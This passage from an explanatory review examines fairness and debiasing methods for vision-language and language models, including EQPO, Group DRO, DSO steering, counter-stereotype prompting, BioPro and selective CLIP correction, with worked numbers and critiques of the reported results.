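EQPO modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that gave Pan and colleagues their best bias scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less computationally demanding alternative to PPO, an older method that needs a second model of similar size to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below that average. Like PPO, GRPO limits how much one round of training can raise or lower the probability of an answer. EQPO uses ten answers per question and scores a correct diagnosis 1 and a wrong one 0.

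If eight of ten answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −2. If only two are correct, the advantages are 2 and −0.5. The squared advantages add up to ten in both cases, so an easy question has about as much influence as a hard one.

GRPO is still widely used, sometimes with changes. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation because dividing can exaggerate small differences when scores are continuous. With the division, two answers scored 0.80 and 0.81 would get advantages as far apart as two answers scored 0 and 1.

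When every question has equal weight in training, larger groups of patients have more influence on the model. A group with 100 times as many patients as another supplies 100 times as many questions and has roughly 100 times the influence.

### Dividing by group size and accuracy

EQPO divides each advantage $A$ by a factor for the patient's group $\gamma$ and another for the dataset $g$ that the image comes from:

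$$A^{EQPO} \propto \frac{A}{T_g\, T_\gamma}, \qquad T = \sqrt{N}\;\bar{r}$$

$N$ is the number of patients from the group or dataset in the current batch, and $\bar{r}$ is their mean reward, which equals the model's accuracy when scores are 0 or 1. Unlike CSD, EQPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch to a fixed spread, so its weights redistribute influence without making the training steps much larger overall.

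Within one dataset, a patient's weight is proportional to $1/(\sqrt{N}\,\bar{r})$, and the total influence of the patient's group is $N$ times that, or $\sqrt{N}/\bar{r}$. The table shows the case where the majority has 100 times as many patients as the minority.

| Method | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, majority | Weight of a minority patient (majority = 1) | Minority's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
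| GRPO | any | any | 1 | 1.0% |
| EQPO | 50% | 50% | 10 | 9.1% |
| EQPO | 25% | 50% | 20 | 16.7% |
| EQPO | 80% | 50% | 6.25 | 5.9% |
| Inverse frequency | any | any | 100 | 50% |

At equal accuracy, EQPO raises the minority's share from about 1 to about 9 per cent. This share shrinks as the minority improves and grows if the minority falls behind. SFLoss would adjust in the same way if a developer kept remeasuring Skew, but that would take extra runs over the training pictures. EQPO needs no extra runs for its measurements because GRPO already scores the model's answers at every step.

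The accuracy term also helps when the largest group has the lowest accuracy, as in the chest X-ray data that Bhosale and colleagues studied. Suppose 70 per cent of patients belong to a group with 40 per cent accuracy and the rest to a group with 60 per cent. Inverse-frequency weighting would count each patient in the smaller, better-served group 2.3 times as much as one in the larger group. With EQPO, the size and accuracy terms almost cancel, and the ratio is 1.02.

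Dai and colleagues argue that a minority's early gains would last, but this part of their argument relies on a penalty for moving away from the original model, and they switched that penalty off in their experiments. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used the weighting formula in *QoQ-Med* to balance different kinds of medical data, such as X-rays and heart recordings, and to balance easy and hard questions. EQPO applies it to groups of patients.

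### Group DRO: training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) ignores group size and tries to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, multiplies it by $e^{\eta L_g}$ at each step and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The step size $\eta$ determines how quickly they change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 2.0. With a step size of 0.1, the worse-off group has 54 per cent of the weight after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would have 82 per cent after ten. A group whose images are inherently hard to diagnose can therefore keep gaining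 weight, whereas EQPO's weights start afresh with each batch.

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO by training a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1 per cent of the training data. Accuracy for the worst-performing group was 48 per cent with ordinary training, 83 per cent with equal sampling of every group and 89 per cent with Group DRO. Both methods lowered average accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent. On a language task, equal sampling lowered the worst group's accuracy from 66 to 65 per cent, while Group DRO raised it to 78.

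These gains depended on stopping early or penalising large parameters. When the networks trained until they fitted every celebrity photograph, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached only 41 per cent accuracy for the worst-off group. Once the training loss is close to zero for every group, weighting it has almost no effect, which is also why the effect of loss weights faded in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

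*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines group DRO with GRPO for mathematics, treating questions of similar difficulty as a group. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9 to 13 per cent higher than with plain GRPO. With patients, the result may depend on how the weights are set. GRPO's loss is a poor measure of which group the model performs worst on, because the advantages for each question add up to zero however many answers are wrong.

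### Finding groups without demographic labels

Many medical datasets don't record age or sex. For patients without these labels, EQPO forms groups from the model's results. Within each dataset, k-means clustering groups patients with similar lists of ten scores. EQPO uses at most ten clusters and picks the number beyond which more would barely improve the fit. Small clusters with low scores then get large weights.

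The order of the ten scores is arbitrary, because each answer is a separate attempt at the same question. Two patients for whom the model is right half the time can have opposite lists. Apart from the number of correct answers, the lists differ mostly by chance, so the clusters probably separate easy patients from hard ones. They match demographic groups only to the extent that some groups are harder to diagnose.

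Dai and colleagues tested how well the clusters matched the real groups by hiding all labels during training and comparing the two afterwards. The adjusted Rand index was 0.109, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as a positive correlation, but it is weak. The match was clearer in some datasets, such as mammograms, where patients over 75 made up 33 per cent of one cluster and 3 per cent of another.

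The resulting weights were extreme. In HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions, the average weight was 2.1 in a cluster of mostly older patients and 0.001 in the majority cluster, so the majority cluster hardly influenced training. The weights did not depend only on how rare a group was, since women aged 18 to 25 had an average weight of 3.0 and men of the same age 0.03. Dai and colleagues warn that clusters may reflect the scanner or hospital instead of the patient.

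### Results on seven datasets

Dai and colleagues trained three MLLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MedGemma-4B and QoQ-Med3-8B, on seven public datasets at once. Together, the datasets contain about 280,000 chest X-rays, brain scans, mammograms, lung ultrasounds and pictures of skin lesions. They grouped patients by recorded sex and four age brackets.

The table compares EQPO with plain GRPO, GRPO with resampling and GRPO with Group DRO. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a disease's cases that the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. The F1 gap is the difference in F1 between the best and worst groups.

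| Training | F1 gap, QoQ-Med3 | F1 gap, MedGemma | F1 gap, Qwen | Accuracy (%), QoQ-Med3 | Accuracy (%), MedGemma | Accuracy (%), Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| With resampling | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 74.0 |
| With Group DRO | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 75.1 |
| EQPO | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 78.7 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
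| EQPO without labels | 0.072 | 0.107 | – | 79.2 | 79.2 | – |

EQPO had the smallest F1 gap for all three models. On QoQ-Med3, it narrowed the gap by 43 per cent compared with plain GRPO, while resampling and Group DRO changed it little. On Qwen, those two methods also narrowed the gap, but they lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points, a loss that EQPO avoided.

The gap on QoQ-Med3 probably narrowed partly because the better-performing groups got worse. Average F1 rose only from 0.301 to 0.302. If no group had lost, improving the worst-off groups enough to narrow the gap by 0.039 would have raised the average by more than 0.001. Predictive parity, the difference between groups in how often a positive diagnosis is wrong, also worsened from 16.6 to 22.7 points.

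The gain on MedGemma may be due to chance. Over four training runs, the F1 gap averaged 0.075 with GRPO and 0.072 with EQPO, and the standard deviation between the GRPO runs was 0.006. The gap fell further on Qwen, from 0.082 to 0.052, but the standard deviation between the GRPO runs was also larger, at 0.022. Dai and colleagues report no standard deviations for QoQ-Med3, where their comparison with GRPO is strongest.

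Clustering without labels had mixed results. It widened MedGemma's F1 gap from 0.080 to 0.107, although average F1 rose from 0.312 to 0.351. On QoQ-Med3, it narrowed the gap to 0.072, but assigning patients to clusters at random produced more than half of that improvement, narrowing the gap to 0.081. Since random clusters contain no information about patients, either the differences are partly noise or uneven weights have some effect regardless of which patients receive them.

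### Why linear scaling was unstable

Dividing by $N$ instead of its square root would give all groups in a dataset equal influence at equal accuracy, as inverse-frequency weighting does. Dai and colleagues tried this on QoQ-Med3 and report that the weights differed by several orders of magnitude and made training numerically unstable.

The problem comes from the make-up of each batch. A random batch of 512 images would contain about 407 chest X-rays, but fewer than half of the batches would contain any lung ultrasounds, and those would usually have only one. Suppose 200 of the X-rays belong to one group and the model is right half the time on every type of image. With linear scaling, the single ultrasound would count 407 × 200 = 81,400 times as much as one of those X-rays. Rescaling the batch to a fixed spread would then shrink the influence of all the other patients, and the training step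 would depend mostly on ten answers about one person. The next batch could push the model in a different direction.

The square root reduces the ratio to 285, which is still large. If the model were right in only one of ten attempts on that ultrasound, the accuracy terms would multiply its weight by another 25. Capping the weights, as Gu and colleagues did, would limit such extremes.

The published results for linear scaling are worse than those for square-root scaling on F1, but they do not show a collapse. The F1 gap was 0.061 rather than 0.053, and average F1 was 0.272 rather than 0.302. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 79.4 per cent.

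### Diagnoses that the model stopped making

Dai and colleagues report that EQPO improved MedGemma's F1 in 25 of 33 combinations of dataset and patient group, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 1. The largest drops, both in HAM10000, were 29 per cent for patients aged 26 to 50 and 21 per cent for those aged 18 to 25. However, their detailed results for the same comparison contain different scores for EQPO, with F1 falling in 14 of the 33 combinations.

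Those detailed results show a more serious problem on ISIC-2020, a dataset of skin lesions of which fewer than 2 per cent are malignant. The scores of the EQPO-trained MedGemma are exactly those of a model that calls every lesion benign. Among patients over 75, 11 per cent of the lesions were malignant, and the model evidently missed them all. Because it missed every malignant lesion in every group, its detection rate was the same for all groups, which gives it a perfect score for equal opportunity. GRPO with resampling had the same problem, while plain GRPO found a few of the cancers.

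The model also seems to have given every mammogram the same grade on a five-point scale. Its reported accuracy was still 87 per cent because each grade is scored separately, so a wrong answer counts as correct for the three grades that are neither chosen nor true. Predictive parity can also be misleading, because a diagnosis the model never makes is scored as having no false positives. This may explain some of MedGemma's apparent improvement on that measure, from 22.4 to 11.7 points.

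EQPO's weights can't correct this kind of failure. If all ten answers for a patient with melanoma are "benign", they all score 0, so their advantages are zero whatever the weight. Because "benign" is nearly always the right answer, the group's mean reward is also high, which lowers its weight. A larger reward for correctly diagnosing a rare disease might help, but only while the model still makes that diagnosis in some of its attempts.

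## Methods that favour the counter-stereotype and the risk of overshooting

Counter-stereotype debiasing gives pictures of male nurses extra influence because the model labels too few men as nurses. If that extra influence continues after the gap between men and women has closed, the model starts to label too few women as nurses instead. This is called overshooting. The summary scores that Cheng and colleagues report, MaxSkew@C and MinSkew@C, cannot reveal it because they don't show which group is ahead. Other researchers have pushed models towards the counter-stereotype in other ways and recorded the direction of the remaining bias.

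### Steering a finished model

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, present Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), which leaves a model's parameters as they are. It adjusts the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The adjustment applies to the outputs $h$ of the normalisation modules, which rescale these numbers at each layer:

$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

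Training finds the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0, which gives the original model, to 1. A developer can change $\lambda$ while the model is in use, which is impossible with fine-tuning.

Training uses only 600 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows a man and a woman with the same occupation, and the model has to answer a question such as "Who is the doctor?" Neither choice is better, so a fair model should choose each gender half the time. The best answer is arguably "both", but the models gave it less than 1 per cent of the time.

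An answer earns −1 if it names the gender that the model currently names more often for that occupation, and +1 if it names the other. If $p$ is the share of stereotypical answers, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \begin{cases} 1 - 2p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ 2p - 1 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases} \;=\; -|2p - 1|$$

Suppose the model picks the woman as the nurse 70 per cent of the time. Picking the man then earns a reward of +1 and picking the woman earns −1, so the average reward is −0.4 and training makes the model pick the man more often. If the share of women falls to 45 per cent, the rewards swap and training makes the model pick the woman more often. The average reward is highest, at 0, when the shares are equal.

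This makes a large overshoot unlikely, but the push does not weaken as the model approaches balance. If a single score determines the choice, the push on that score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is nearly three times as large at 51 per cent as at 90 per cent. The model therefore tends to swing around the balance point, by an amount that depends on the step size.

CSD's weights, such as the 29-to-1 ratio in the nurse example, move towards balance only when someone measures Skew again, which happens at most once per epoch. If the model reached balance halfway through an epoch, training would still give male nurses extra influence for the remaining 24,000 or so pictures. DSO makes only five updates per round of training. However, CSD has a safeguard that DSO lacks, because its pictures have correct labels. A model that recognises every nurse has zero Skew whatever the weights, so overshooting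 is mainly a risk for pictures that are hard for the model to classify.

### What steering did to bias and accuracy

The table shows results on SocialCounterfactuals for the original model, for a moderate strength chosen to preserve scores on the MMMU exam questions, and for full strength. The gender gap is the absolute difference between the shares of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers, averaged over occupations. A gap of 26 per cent means the model picks one gender about 63 per cent of the time. Accuracy is measured with two people who have different occupations, so only one answer is right.

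| Model | Gender gap (%) | Accuracy (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 / 22.9 / 15.9 | 95.7 / 95.1 / 94.0 | 41.3 / 39.9 / 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 / 15.4 / 8.7 | 96.5 / 95.7 / 80.0 | 46.0 / 44.9 / 37.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9 / 23.5 / 10.7 | 92.4 / 90.5 / 82.8 | 40.2 / 41.0 / 39.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 / 19.3 / 15.0 | 95.4 / 95.9 / 95.4 | 46.7 / 48.1 / 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2 / 24.6 / 23.4 | 94.8 / 94.2 / 88.0 | 37.0 / 40.0 / 36.6 |

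DSO narrowed the gender gap in all five models, but random guessing would also narrow it. At full strength, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell to 80 per cent, as it would if the model guessed at random on 35 per cent of the pairs. That much guessing would by itself narrow the gap from 25.8 to about 17 per cent, which is more than half of the improvement. At moderate strength, accuracy fell too little for guessing to explain much of the improvement.

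On another dataset, GenderBias-VL, the gap for Gemma-3-12B narrowed from 35.0 to 19.6 per cent at full strength, while accuracy fell from 96.8 to 72.5 per cent. Guessing alone could explain the smaller gap. The model's MMMU score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only a general benchmark would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not compare DSO with fine-tuning methods such as CSD, arguing that these have no adjustable strength. Their tests on race covered only white and Black workers.

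### The direction of the remaining bias

The same experiments include a signed gap, which is positive if stereotypical answers are more common overall. DSO overshot most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, on the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The signed gap fell from 53.7 to −5.2 per cent. The unsigned gap was 6.6 per cent, so most occupations must have moved slightly past balance, as one would expect from a reward that changes sign at that point.

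Nothing stops a correction of fixed size from overshooting. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes the difference between a model's activations for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples and adds that same vector every time. In a hiring test reported in *DSO*, CAA moved Gemma-3-12B's signed gap from 0.8 to −13.2 per cent. The unsigned gap grew from 36.7 to 65.4 per cent, so the model picked one gender about 83 per cent of the time for a typical occupation.

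DSO reduced the unsigned gap in the hiring test to 19.8 per cent, but the signed gap rose to 13.5. The original value of 0.8 was close to zero only because stereotypical preferences for some jobs cancelled anti-stereotypical preferences for others. If every occupation counts equally, the two published figures are enough to separate them:

| Gemma-3-12B, hiring | Unsigned gap | Signed gap | Stereotypical part | Anti-stereotypical part |
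|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.7 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| CAA | 65.4 | −13.2 | 26.1 | 39.3 |
| DSO | 19.8 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 3.2 |

DSO removed most of the anti-stereotypical preferences and left the stereotypical ones almost intact. The model became less biased on average, but a larger share of its remaining bias was stereotypical. CAA strengthened both kinds of preference, perhaps because its steering vector favoured the same gender for most jobs.

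### Telling a model the opposite of the stereotype

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured overshooting more directly. The study used text models and changed only the prompt, so its results are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Each test sentence mentions two people by occupation, and the model has to decide which of them a pronoun refers to. A sentence is stereotypical if "she" refers to the nurse and anti-stereotypical if "he" does.

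Before each question, the researchers inserted a false statement that reversed the stereotype, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". A milder version replaced "all" with "most". For comparison, they also used ordinary debiasing prompts to ask for fair answers. In the table, accuracy covers only the sentences whose grammar determines the answer. Selection bias is the absolute difference between how often a model picks an occupation for male and for female pronouns, averaged over 40 occupations. The correlation compares this bias, occupation by occupation, with the model's bias when it continues a text. A negative correlation means the pattern has reversed.

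| Model and prompt | Accuracy, stereotypical (%) | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical (%) | Selection bias (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no debiasing | 99.0 | 97.0 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| Debiasing prompt | 97.8 | 93.7 | 11.8 | 0.94 |
| "Most" | 90.3 | 99.3 | 18.1 | −0.74 |
| "All" | 83.3 | 99.5 | 29.0 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, no debiasing | 98.4 | 91.5 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Debiasing prompt | 98.5 | 89.8 | 25.8 | 0.96 |
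| "Most" | 95.4 | 96.6 | 9.3 | −0.47 |
| "All" | 80.5 | 95.4 | 18.1 | −0.62 |

Llama 3 70B initially had little bias, and the "all" prompt gave it three times as much in the opposite direction. The same prompt reduced the bias of Llama 3 8B, although it also reversed that model's pattern. If the direction of bias reversed for nearly every occupation, the prompt shifted selection bias by about 39 points in the larger model and 46 in the smaller one. These shifts were similar, and the result depended mostly on each model's initial bias. In Falcon 40B, the prompt lowered selection bias from 28 to 15 per cent without reversing the pattern.

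These results support measuring a model's own bias before correcting it, as CSD does. They also show that a bias score that ignores direction can improve even when a model has switched to the opposite stereotype. However, part of the effect is that models follow instructions, such as a prompt about male flutists, and larger models may follow them better.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried a method closer to CSD's resampling. They placed 100 solved anti-stereotypical examples before each question they gave Llama 3 8B. Selection bias was 20.6 per cent when every occupation appeared equally often in the examples, and 15.1 per cent when each appeared in proportion to the model's measured bias on it.

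This weighting overcorrected the bias in sentences with a clear answer, where it often changed direction, even for carpenters and construction workers. It undercorrected in ambiguous sentences, where the bias shrank but kept its direction. This is probably because each occupation had a single weight for both kinds of sentence, although the model's bias had been only 7 per cent in the clear ones and 49 per cent in the ambiguous ones. CSD has the same limitation, since an easy and a difficult picture of a male nurse get the same gender Skew.

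### Questions that properly depend on a group

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies only to men. A synagogue may consider only Jewish candidates for executive director, whereas most employers are not allowed to consider religion. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed for text models, 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. Their own benchmarks pair 1,000 questions on which groups should be treated differently with 1,000 on which they should not. They found that existing debiasing methods can make models worse at the questions that call for different treatment.

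*BioPro* (Lin, Ma et al., 2026) applies the idea to image captions. In one example, a skateboarder's gender is unclear, yet LLaVA-1.5 describes "a young man". The corrected model writes "a person". In another example, a woman in a coat and scarf is talking on the phone, and the caption should still call her a woman.

BioPro needs no training. It takes pairs of pictures that differ only in gender, subtracts the model's internal vectors for each pair and finds the main directions of the differences, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes the part of a new picture's vector $h$ that lies along them:

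$$h' = (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

Pictures of clearly male or female people usually have a larger component along these directions, so BioPro leaves a picture unchanged if its component exceeds a threshold. The table shows how many captions contained a gendered word.

| Model | Version | Gender unclear (%) | Gender clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| | BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 |
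| | BioPro on every picture | 20.3 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Original | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| | BioPro | 12.3 | 64.1 |
| | BioPro on every picture | 11.3 | 55.5 |

The selection is far from perfect. For LLaVA-1.5, it preserved gendered words in an additional 7 per cent of the clear pictures, but it also led to slightly more unsupported guesses about the unclear ones. Even with selection, the share of clear pictures with a gendered caption fell by nearly 12 points. Whether that is a loss depends on how the captions are used, since "a person" is a correct but less informative description of a woman.

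BioPro also has to favour the counter-stereotype when it is used to generate pictures. For a typical occupation, 93 per cent of the pictures from the image generator FLUX.1-dev showed the more common gender. Removing the gender directions lowered this share only to 92 per cent. Adding a term that moves the vectors towards the less common gender lowered it to 68 per cent, which fits the argument for counteracting a bias rather than just diluting it. Requests that specified a gender still produced the wrong one in only 0.2 per cent of cases.

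### Selective correction of CLIP

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that decides for each search whether to correct it. A search for "a photo of a doctor" should return a balanced set of people, while a search for a household object should stay as it is. The method finds the picture that best matches the search and checks how well descriptions of social groups match the same picture. If they match it almost as well as the search does, the method adjusts the encoder for that search, using a reward that favours groups under-represented in the results, and then resets it.

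The researchers compared correcting every search with correcting only the selected ones. Both lowered MaxSkew for age from 0.42 with the original CLIP to 0.15, using LinkedIn's version of the measure on the top 1,000 pictures. But accuracy on ImageNet, which consists mostly of objects, was 54.0 per cent when they corrected every search and 70.4 per cent when they corrected only the selected ones.

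That 16-point difference reflects this particular correction more than uniform correction in general. In the same experiments, three existing methods that treat every search alike lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by at most 4 points. They did little to reduce age skew, but one of them, Zhang and colleagues' joint correction of pictures and captions, reduced gender skew on the UTKFace dataset to 0.048, compared with 0.051 for the selective method, and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. On FACET, a more varied set of photographs, gender skew remained at 0.46 with the joint correction, compared with 0.05 for the selective method.

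Recognising when gender is relevant to a search is also much harder than telling a doctor from a household object. "A photo of a male doctor" should return men, yet such searches trigger the correction. The share of top-ten results showing the requested gender fell only from 69 to 67 per cent, because the reward for matching the search counteracted the reward for balance. Without the matching reward, the share fell to 53 per cent.

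### The case for uniform correction

Supporters of uniform correction can reply that someone or something has to decide each exception, and that the decision may be biased or mistaken. Han and colleagues' check relies on CLIP's own similarity scores. It missed some searches for people because objects and scenery dominated the best match, and it applied the correction to a cake because the cake had human figurines on it. When the check misses a search for people, the stereotype stays in place, and users cannot easily see that this has happened.

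People also disagree about which differences are legitimate. The rules on military service are a matter of law, but whether a company should make a special effort to hire from an under-represented group is a question of values. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject the values behind some of their benchmarks. Sivakumar and colleagues refer to the "We're All Equal" position, which treats any skew between groups as a sign of structural bias that needs correcting, so someone who holds it would want a good reason for each exception.

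A developer can respect that position and still have the model answer questions about military service correctly by applying uniform correction only to tasks where group membership should never matter, such as deciding which of two people in scrubs is the doctor. The developer could then apply the correction without judging each question individually, but would still have to test whether it had changed the model's answers outside those tasks.
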